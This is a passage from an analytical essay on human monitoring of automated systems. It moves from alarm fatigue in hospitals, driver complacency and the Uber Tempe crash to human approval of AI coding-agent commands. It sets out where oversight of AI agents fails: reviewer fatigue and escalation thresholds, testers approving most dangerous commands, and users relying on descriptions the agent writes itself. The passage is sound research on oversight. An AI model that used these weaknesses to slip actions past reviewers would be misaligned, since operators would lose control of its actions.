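A perfectly rational operator would also miss more dangers as they became rarer. Let p be the prevalence, and let x be the strength of the evidence that a command is dangerous. Before looking, the odds of danger are p/(1 − p). Looking multiplies those odds by how much likelier that evidence is from a dangerous command than from a safe one. For the two overlapping bell curves of signal detection theory, this factor is e raised to the power d′x. Refusing the command is worthwhile once the resulting odds exceed the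 cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Solving for x gives the best criterion:

c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] / d′

The table shows the hit rate that this criterion produces for an operator with a d′ of 2.

| Dangerous commands | Both mistakes equally costly | Miss 50 times as costly | Miss 1,000 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 46% | 97% | over 99% |
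| 1 in 100 | 10% | 75% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 31% | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 5% | 44% |

An operator can catch nearly all dangerous commands only by refusing many safe ones. When one command in 100 is dangerous and missing it is 50 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the operator catches 75% of the dangerous commands and refuses 9% of the safe ones. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the operator catches 98% but refuses more than half of the safe commands, which few companies would tolerate for long.

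Real operators have to learn the prevalence. Suppose an operator starts out believing that one command in 100 is dangerous, and gives that estimate the same weight as 100 observed commands. They then see ten commands a day, all harmless. Their estimate falls to one in 1,000 after 90 days and one in 1,900 after 180. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, using the best criterion for each estimate lowers the hit rate from 75% at the start to 31% after 90 days and 21% after 180.

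The reasoning is sound only while the system stays the same. A new model, a new task or access to a live database can suddenly make dangerous commands more likely, but the operator's estimate still includes 1,800 harmless commands from before the change. Even if nothing has changed, 1,800 harmless commands in a row rule out, at 95% confidence, only a rate of dangerous commands above about one in 600. Rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 are both consistent with that record.

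People in prevalence experiments are less reluctant to report a target than would be optimal under the formula if misses and false alarms were equally bad. Under that assumption, an observer who makes 10% misses and 10% false alarms at a prevalence of 50% should miss 45% of targets at a prevalence of 5%, and 59% at 2%. Most low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and the usual miss rates were lower, at 30% to 40%. The prevalence effect is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. The assumption that both mistakes are equally bad is much harder to defend in mammography or on a production database, where a miss may be disastrous and a false alarm requires a second look.

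### Checking a reliable system less often

The formula assumes that the operator looks at every case. But people may look at an automated system less often because it has been reliable, a tendency called automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that this harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed.

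For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with variable reliability. Other participants, who only had to monitor the system, detected failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability.

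The last result suggests that people had moved their attention to the steering and fuel tasks, and had not simply lost the ability to monitor. An operator doing other work while an agent runs is in a similar position. However, the experiment lasted two hours and included enough failures to calculate detection rates. Someone who has seen no failure in six months has even less reason to look, but we can't estimate the size of that effect from this study.

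It is also unfair to call every reduction in checking complacent, because checking takes time and a reliable system needs less of it. Suppose an agent's errors do damage gradually until somebody notices. Let k be the cost of one check, r the number of errors per hour, h the damage done by each hour of an unnoticed error, and T the time between checks. An error then goes unnoticed for T/2 on average, and the total cost per hour is

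k/T + rhT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2k/(rh)). If a check takes one minute, an error occurs every 100 hours, and each hour an error goes unnoticed adds two hours of repair work, the operator should check about every 1.3 hours. If errors become 100 times rarer, the best interval grows tenfold, to about 13 hours. An operator checking that rarely would leave most errors unnoticed for hours but still be making the best use of their time.

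It is harder to say whether Parasuraman's participants were being sensible. Some of those whose automation had constant reliability were using a routine that was consistently poor, so they had good reason to keep checking it. To criticize participants as complacent, researchers would need to compare how often they looked with how often they should have looked, given their other tasks.

The rule also fails when harm happens all at once. Deleting a database takes seconds, so an operator who checks every hour will almost always be too late to stop it, however reliable the agent has been. Checking less often is not a real improvement in this case, because even the original schedule gave almost no protection. The designer has to make the system hold the command until somebody approves it, or have the operator watch continuously, as carmakers ask of drivers.

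### Drivers in their first month with automation

Partial driving automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people such cars for a month and filmed them driving. The first of these studies, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), followed ten volunteers in a Volvo S90 with a system called Pilot Assist. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel.

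At first, drivers were about as likely to be disengaged with automation as without it. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to be disengaged as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to 29 drivers in three groups, with the original ten as group A. The table gives the share of highway driving time that drivers spent using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something similar with their hands.

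| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 7.9 |

In the first fortnight, groups A and B were less distracted when using Pilot Assist than when driving without it, perhaps because it was new and they did not yet trust it. Their distraction while using it then more than tripled. But group B's figure of 24.7% for weeks 3 and 4 comes from ten people who used Pilot Assist for a total of 0.6 hours, so it represents about nine minutes of distraction. In group A, the rise was statistically significant for driving with both hands off the wheel, but not for all these activities combined. Drivers also chose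 when to switch the system on, and they may have saved it for easier traffic as they got to know it. There is reasonable evidence that distraction rose, but the size of the rise is very uncertain.

Group C provided far more data and showed no such change. Its members were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the first fortnight onwards. They drove after two software updates, covered much more highway, and had training that emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the training for groups A and B had stressed its limits. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan could not say whether the software explained the difference. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that driving a lot on roads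 where the system works well may have led to the early distraction. The different training is another plausible cause. Whatever the cause, adaptation can be over within days, so a company that takes its baseline measurement in the second week may have missed it.

Learning was clearer among Tesla drivers. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) observed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove with Tesla's Autopilot for a month, covering 12,161 miles with the system on. If the car did not sense a hand turning the wheel slightly, it showed a silent reminder, then sounded warnings, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

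Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while sequences that went beyond the first reminder fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before it escalated its warnings. Around the initial reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Mueller and colleagues coded behaviour only from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it, so this figure doesn't describe the whole drive. The drivers also differed widely, and one accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

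The initial reminders also became about half a second shorter after the first week and then stayed at roughly that length. A company that recorded only how quickly its operators answered prompts would have seen an early, lasting improvement, even though the drivers were spending more of the time around each reminder looking away from the road and doing other things. Response times to a familiar prompt are therefore not a measure of attention.

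The field studies measured distraction but not how often drivers missed a real hazard, which would have required many more miles or a staged danger. Four weeks is too short to show whether distraction keeps rising, levels off or falls after a fright. The steady figures in group C are consistent with a plateau, but distraction a third of the time would already be a serious problem for a driver who may have only seconds to react.

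### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records in unusual detail what the operator was doing.

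The operator had joined Uber nine months earlier and had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber's test fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes that evening, and the operator spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Records from streaming services showed that the operator's phone was playing a television show throughout the trip. The longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

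The pedestrian was walking a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The operator looked down six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Investigators found that the operator would have had a clear view for at least 5.6 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

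The operator seems to have started the watch disengaged, rather than losing attention during it. The show was already playing before the car reached a public road, the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and investigators ruled out fatigue. Adaptation over months would look like this, but one evening's record is not enough to show that the habit had grown over time. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed this operator's earlier videos, and some people might have watched television on their first unsupervised trip.

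About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and the operator took manual control three seconds later. Later on the same trip, the operator failed, unaided, to notice a pedestrian. This is a single pair of events, but it is a good reason not to treat a record of answering alarms as evidence that someone is watching between alarms.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because of the phone. It described prolonged visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and said Uber had contributed to the crash by failing to recognise and counter that risk. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, partly to run more cars. One person then had to monitor the road and record events, with no colleague to notice phone use. Managers could review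 video from inside the cars but rarely did, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation.

Even with such infrequent checks, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The Tempe operator had no disciplinary record and had received an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017. So Uber had evidence that distraction was a recurring problem among its operators, but it did not routinely measure which of them were still watching the road.

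The automation also gave the operator almost no help. It first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then held back braking and warnings for one second, and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. Uber had built in the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve for no reason. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulation, that warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact.

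## Choosing how often the system should call

Designers of systems that detect rare dangers have to worry about false alarms, as Uber did. Because the dangers are rare, even an accurate detector will usually be wrong when it calls someone. Operators who have answered a hundred false alarms may be slow to answer the real one, so designers have to decide how likely a danger must be before the system calls.

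### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one of them is harmful. A detector screens every action and escalates those it flags. It flags 95% of harmful actions and only 1% of harmless ones, which sounds accurate. But 1% of 9,999 harmless actions is about 100 false alarms a day, against 0.95 true ones. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true, is

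0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.9%

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave ten false alarms a day, and only about 9% of alarms would be true. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless actions.

These figures assume that the detector improves and still flags 95% of harmful actions. A company that instead raises the alarm threshold on the same detector will also miss more harmful actions. If the detector's scores follow the two bell curves of signal detection theory, its d′ is about 4, and a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless actions flags only 81% of harmful ones.

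The positive predictive value also depends on how common harm is. If one action in 100 were harmful, about half of the original detector's alarms would be true. A test on a collection full of harmful actions is therefore a poor guide to how often an operator's alarms will be true.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have long used detectors like this at the bedside. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent on-screen messages, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 of these audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

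Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's leads, accounted for 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other alarms were too.

A true alarm may also require no action. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, not counting those from a patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. A nurse who treats most of these alarms as unimportant is therefore usually right, but all 12 of the longer episodes were life-threatening.

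Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They called an alarm actionable if it correctly showed a condition that led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By that standard, 87% of alarms about patients' conditions were non-actionable in intensive care, as were 99% on an ordinary ward.

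The researchers then timed how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. The table groups these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The modelled times come from a statistical curve fitted to all the responses, including the very slow ones.

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care, modelled | Intensive care, median | Ward, modelled | Ward, median |
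|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 1.6 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 6.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 16.0 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min |

The modelled times rise steadily, but the ward's median was shortest in the group with the most earlier alarms. The delay in that group came from the slowest responses. Nurses answered many alarms as quickly as before, but took almost an hour or longer to answer a quarter of them, compared with about 18 minutes or longer in the group with the fewest earlier alarms.

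Frequent alarms may not have caused the delays. A child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours is probably sicker than most, and a nurse with sick patients has less time to check each alarm. The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload or severity of illness. The groups with the most previous alarms contained only 27 responses in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

The same hospital later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients over 551 hours. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses came sooner when they had only one patient, when no family member was at the bedside, and when they had already answered an alarm from the same patient. They came soonest for lethal heart rhythms. Response times grew by about 15% with each hour of the shift, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth,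 according to McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care.

Nurses reached the patient in under a minute on average when the alarm was actionable. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that 50 of 11,745 alarms were critical. So nurses were slow to answer alarms in general but quick to answer most of the important ones. An average over all alarms would have hidden this difference.

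### Slow responses and harmed patients

HealthDay reports that none of the slow responses endangered any of the 100 patients. This is reassuring about that ward, but 100 patients are too few to establish that slow responses are safe. Even if slow responses harmed 3% of a hospital's patients, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no harm among 100 of them.

In hospitals, failures to respond to alarms have killed patients. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) describes a 60-year-old man in intensive care with a head injury. His monitor signalled a rising heart rate and falling blood oxygen, but staff responded only an hour later, when another alarm showed that he had stopped breathing. He suffered irreversible brain damage and died several days later.

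The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty resulted in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. The Commission warns that hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the figures can't be used to determine how common the events are or whether they are increasing.

The reports also cover failures that have little to do with nurses' fatigue. Staff had wrongly turned off an alarm in 36 events, the alarm system was missing or inadequate in 30, and the alarm was not audible in all areas in 25. The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it. Some staff may have turned alarms off because too many were false, which would make frequent alarms a cause of death even when nobody was slow to answer. But we can't tell from the reports how many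 patients would have lived if the monitors had sounded less often.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

A drug alert is closer to an agent's permission prompt than a bedside alarm is, because it interrupts a doctor who is about to prescribe something and must then either change the order or override the alert. Studies have found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of these alerts (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*). Many overrides are correct because the doctor has information about the patient that the software lacks.

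Ancker and colleagues analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and about a fifth of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with the acceptance rate 30% lower for each additional reminder.

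The estimated 30% drop could reflect fatigue or a shortage of time. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians had time to act on only a fixed number, an increase from 3.2 to 4.2 would reduce the share they accepted by 24%, which is within the estimate's confidence interval of 18% to 40%. Clinicians may therefore have lacked time for the extra reminders without becoming any less willing to act on them.

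Repeating an alert also seems to make people less likely to act on it. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats. Acceptance of reminders was also lower when a larger share of them were repeats. A coding agent that keeps asking to run the same harmless command could similarly lead its operator to approve requests out of habit.

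The evidence on what happens over months is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found an early peak followed by a decline in only one, a flu vaccination reminder that probably became less useful as patients got vaccinated elsewhere. But they also cite a study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is long enough to be relevant to day 180. Part of that fall could reflect fewer worthwhile alerts, though, because a doctor may run out of suitable patients over that time.

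### Distrust, overload or good judgement

The term "alarm fatigue" describes slower or fewer responses after many alarms that needed no action, but it doesn't explain them. One explanation is that people learn to distrust the alarm. Bonafide and colleagues cite laboratory experiments from the 1990s in which people exposed to many false alarms quickly learned to ignore alarms or answer them more slowly.

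People may match their response rate to the alarm's reliability, which is called probability matching. An operator who did this with the original detector would answer about one alarm in 106 and almost always miss the harmful action. Matching is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike, because the operator should then answer either all of them or none. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless check, answering is worthwhile once more than about 2% of alarms are true. The operator should then ignore every alarm when 0.9% are true and answer every alarm when 9% are true, but an operator who matched would still ignore 91% of alarms in the second case.

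Overloaded people might trust the alarms but have too little time or attention to deal with them all. They should recover as soon as the load drops, whereas distrust would take longer to unlearn. Both true and false alarms can overload people. Ancker and colleagues found no link between how often clinicians accepted reminders and how many patients they saw, so overload in their data would have to come from the complexity of each visit and the number of reminders in it.

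The quick responses to actionable alarms in Philadelphia fit a more favourable explanation, that nurses were answering the alarms they judged most important first. Such triage lengthens average response times without making patients less safe. Nurses can do it because they know their patients and because monitors make different sounds for different dangers. An operator whose permission prompts all look the same, and who doesn't know what the agent was doing, has much less information for judging which prompts matter.

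Asking people whether they feel tired of alarms won't settle which explanation is right. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, one participant said the hospital's alerts caused no fatigue because staff did not rely on them. In a survey, this answer would count as a success. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence of how strongly it depends on the number of alarms.

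A study of train drivers found no decline in responses. *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024), conducted for the US Federal Railroad Administration, tested for habituation, a weaker response to a sound after many repetitions. Nine locomotive engineers each drove a simulated freight train for four to six hours. The cab had an alerter, a device that sounds at intervals and stops the train if the driver fails to acknowledge it. The researchers analysed data from eight of the engineers.

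The researchers occasionally played an unfamiliar tone, which should temporarily restore the response of someone who has become used to the alerter. They compared responses to the alerter before and after these tones and watched more than 40 hours of video, but saw no sign of habituation. The engineers responded to 59 of the 68 unfamiliar tones within 15 seconds.

With only eight people in a simulator for a few hours, the study can't rule out a moderate effect or show what happens over months. Two of the engineers said they felt more attentive than usual because the route and the simulator were new to them. Unlike a false alarm, the alerter stops the train if ignored, so the engineers had no reason to learn to ignore it. Ozdemir and colleagues recommend repeating the work on real locomotives.

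They also describe Italian research on a driver who missed a stop signal despite pressing the button to acknowledge an audible warning. Many experienced drivers there rested a finger on the button and pressed it at the first sound, without looking at the display that explained the warning. As with the Tesla drivers, a quick response did not show that they were paying attention.

### Reducing alarms without losing the true ones

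Hospitals can often prevent many alarms by changing a few settings. One patient in a study by Drew and colleagues had a heart rate of about 130 to 135, and the monitor was set to sound an alarm above 130. It produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have prevented many of them by raising the limit or silencing alerts about a heart condition the staff already knew about.

A short delay before an alarm sounds can also help. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), a study of a newborn unit in Kenya, recorded 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would have stayed silent for nearly all of those. But staff would learn of every real emergency half a minute later, and even a short episode may be harmful. Uber's delay was only one second, but it took up most of the time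 left before the impact.

It is harder to show that people respond better once there are fewer alarms. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot project in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit, where new settings and staff training cut alarms from 64,500 to 49,319 but were not enough to improve alarm fatigue. This is less surprising given that, if 10% of the alarms had been true and the change had removed only false ones, the share of true alarms would have risen to only 13%.

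Acceptance rates can rise even when nobody's behaviour has changed. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before it retired the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards, so acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%. Removing half of all alerts, if the pharmacists had been overriding every one of those removed, would have doubled acceptance without changing any decisions. The pharmacists still had fewer interruptions. To find out whether people responded better, a hospital would need to compare their responses to the same important alerts before and after the change.

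Training in how to manage alarms might improve responses more directly. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs, and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. This measure is more useful than the number of alarms, but other changes between the two periods could have contributed to the improvement.

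Recent reviews find a widespread problem and few well-tested solutions. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed, but the count does not reflect how large or reliable each result was. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) discusses ranking drug alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overriding the most serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress alerts a doctor is likely to ignore. Only single-site studies have shown that these methods are feasible. Suppression by machine learning is also dangerous because doctors who wrongly ignore an important alert would be training the software to hide it.

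### When escalating everything is worse

A cautious designer might respond to all this uncertainty by sending every action to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how this could let more dangerous actions through. The simulated reviewer gets worse as the workload grows:

r(load) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × excess load)

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, and the excess load is the number of reviews beyond the reviewer's capacity. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and r_min, the lowest reliability, at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there.

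Turan applied this formula to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be difficult, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An automatic guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and actions above a threshold went to the reviewer. The best threshold balances the risk of letting dangerous actions pass without review, which grows as the threshold rises, against the risk of exhausting the reviewer, which grows as it falls.

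| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As Turan states, the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If reviewers did not tire, escalating everything would be best. When every action goes to the reviewer, the guard's judgement no longer matters, and what gets through depends on the fatigue curve and the order of the actions. With a capacity of 25 and dangerous actions spread evenly through the 125 actions, the formula gives 52%, close to the simulated 57%.

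The curve also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, never recovers with rest, and tires equally from true and false alarms, which is simpler than how real people behave. The slope and capacity did not come from an experiment, and Turan calls for a human study to measure them. The percentages should not guide staffing decisions, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous and only one person labelled them.

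The logic behind the best threshold is more general. Once the reviewer has begun to tire, one more escalation is worthwhile only if

chance the action is dangerous × r > slope × dangerous actions still to come

The left side is the harm that the extra review prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes by making the reviewer less reliable later. This applies only until reliability reaches its lowest level, because further reviews then do no more damage in the model. If r is 0.7 and the reviewer has five dangerous actions still to come, an action is worth escalating only if its chance of being dangerous exceeds about 14%.

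The same formula applies to the agent that takes one harmful action in 10,000. The table below assumes a capacity of 25 reviews, a reviewer who tires but starts fresh each day, and a detector whose threshold the company can adjust. The last column replaces this reviewer with a rational one who never tires, has a d′ of 2, knows the share of true alarms, and treats a miss as 50 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless action.

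| Harmless actions flagged | Alarms a day | Harmful actions flagged | True alarms | Harmful actions stopped by the tiring reviewer | Harmful actions stopped by the rational reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 100% | 0.01% | 20% | 5% |
| 1% | 101 | 95% | 0.9% | 52% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 81% | 7.5% | 81% | 77% |
| 0.01% | 1.6 | 60% | 37% | 60% | 60% |

Of these four thresholds, the one that flags 0.1% of harmless actions works best for both reviewers, even though the detector then misses almost a fifth of the harmful ones. The exact figures depend on invented numbers, but the rational reviewer's results show that more escalation can backfire even without fatigue. That reviewer cannot see the detector's score for each action, so weak alarms reduce the reviewer's confidence in strong ones. Showing the score with each alarm would avoid that loss, provided the reviewer knew how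 to interpret it.

Extra staff would help the tiring reviewer more than a stricter threshold would. Under Turan's formula, four people who each took about 25 of the 101 daily alarms would stop nearly 95% of the harmful actions. Extra staff would not help the rational reviewer, because the share of true alarms would still be 0.9%. A company therefore needs to know whether its operators are overloaded or distrustful before it hires more.

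Earlier work on learning to defer, in which a model learns when to pass a case to a person, dealt with parts of this problem. According to Turan, DeCCaF weighs some mistakes more heavily than others and limits how many cases each expert receives, but assumes that an expert's error rate stays the same however many cases they handle. FALCON lets the expert's performance decline along a fatigue curve based on psychological research. DeCCaF suits a team with a firm limit on its hours, while FALCON is better when people keep accepting cases after their judgement has deteriorated. Turan applied these ideas to the actions of AI agents.

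The threshold could also change during a shift. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for sailors who watch for cyberattacks on a submarine. The system would estimate how busy the crew was from information it already had, such as the vessel's depth and the number of nearby ships, and hold back low-value alerts at busy times. It would separately estimate the risk of an attack and lower the threshold when that risk was high, so that a busy crew would still hear about serious threats. Conklin and colleagues present the link between these measurements and the quality of human review as an untested hypothesis.

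They would also keep a record of every alert the system handled alone and occasionally make the operator review some. Random checks would find very little if harm were as rare as in the example above. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector misses 0.19 harmful actions a day, and an operator who checked 100 random actions daily would find one about every 500 days. About 90 actions a day fall just below the threshold but would have been flagged at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and these contain about 0.14 harmful ones. A second person who reviewed all 90 could expect to see one harmful action a week, although that would be too late to save a deleted database with no backup.

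## Asking people to approve an AI agent's actions

Turan's simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action until the workload grew too large. When Anthropic tested real people on a similar task, approving commands for its coding agent Claude Code, they missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

### What a permission prompt shows

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked all users for approval before most actions that could change something, such as running a shell command. Users can still choose this behavior, called Manual mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software around the model first checks each action against the user's rules. Rules that forbid an action override rules that require approval, which override rules that allow it. Commands that only list or search files run without approval. For most other commands, the agent stops and asks the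 user to approve.

The prompt in the documentation's example contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and a question about whether to proceed. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands of that form, approve it and switch to an automatic mode, or refuse. If the user gives a reason for refusing, the agent takes it into account and continues. Otherwise it stops. If the user chooses to stop being asked about a shell command, the software saves a rule that usually applies to every later session on the same project.

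Three of the four answers let the command run, and two of those also reduce the number of later prompts. The example doesn't show what the command would change or whether the user could undo it. The agent writes the description, so a user who reads only that line is relying on the agent's account, as Grigorev did.

Since nothing runs until somebody answers, almost everything depends on whether the operator judges the command correctly.

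### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people would approve a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command could not run, because only the text on the screen had changed.

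The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to its auto mode classifier, a language model that decides whether an action may run, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The other numbers in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
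|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

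### What a person adds to the classifier

If a person and the classifier both had to approve every command, the person would make a difference only to the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Testers caught six of those, or about 5%. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

It would be easy to expect more. The testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the classifier missed 11.0%, and multiplying those rates suggests that both would miss only 9.5%, so that the pair would stop 90.5%. But the multiplication assumes that testers are as good at catching the commands that slip past the classifier as they are at catching the rest. At 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The correct calculation uses the miss rate for those commands in particular:

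chance that both miss = 0.110 × (110 ÷ 116) = 0.104

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed. If the 1,053 results are independent, this gap is unlikely to be chance, although the true rate for allowed commands could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. People and classifiers probably tend to find the same commands alarming or harmless. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a handful, the 116 results where the classifier allowed the command might come from just one or two of them, and the 5% would be weak evidence about other commands.

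A real pairing of a person and a classifier could also do worse than 89.6%. The testers worked without a classifier, and people who know that something else has already checked a command have less reason to read it.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

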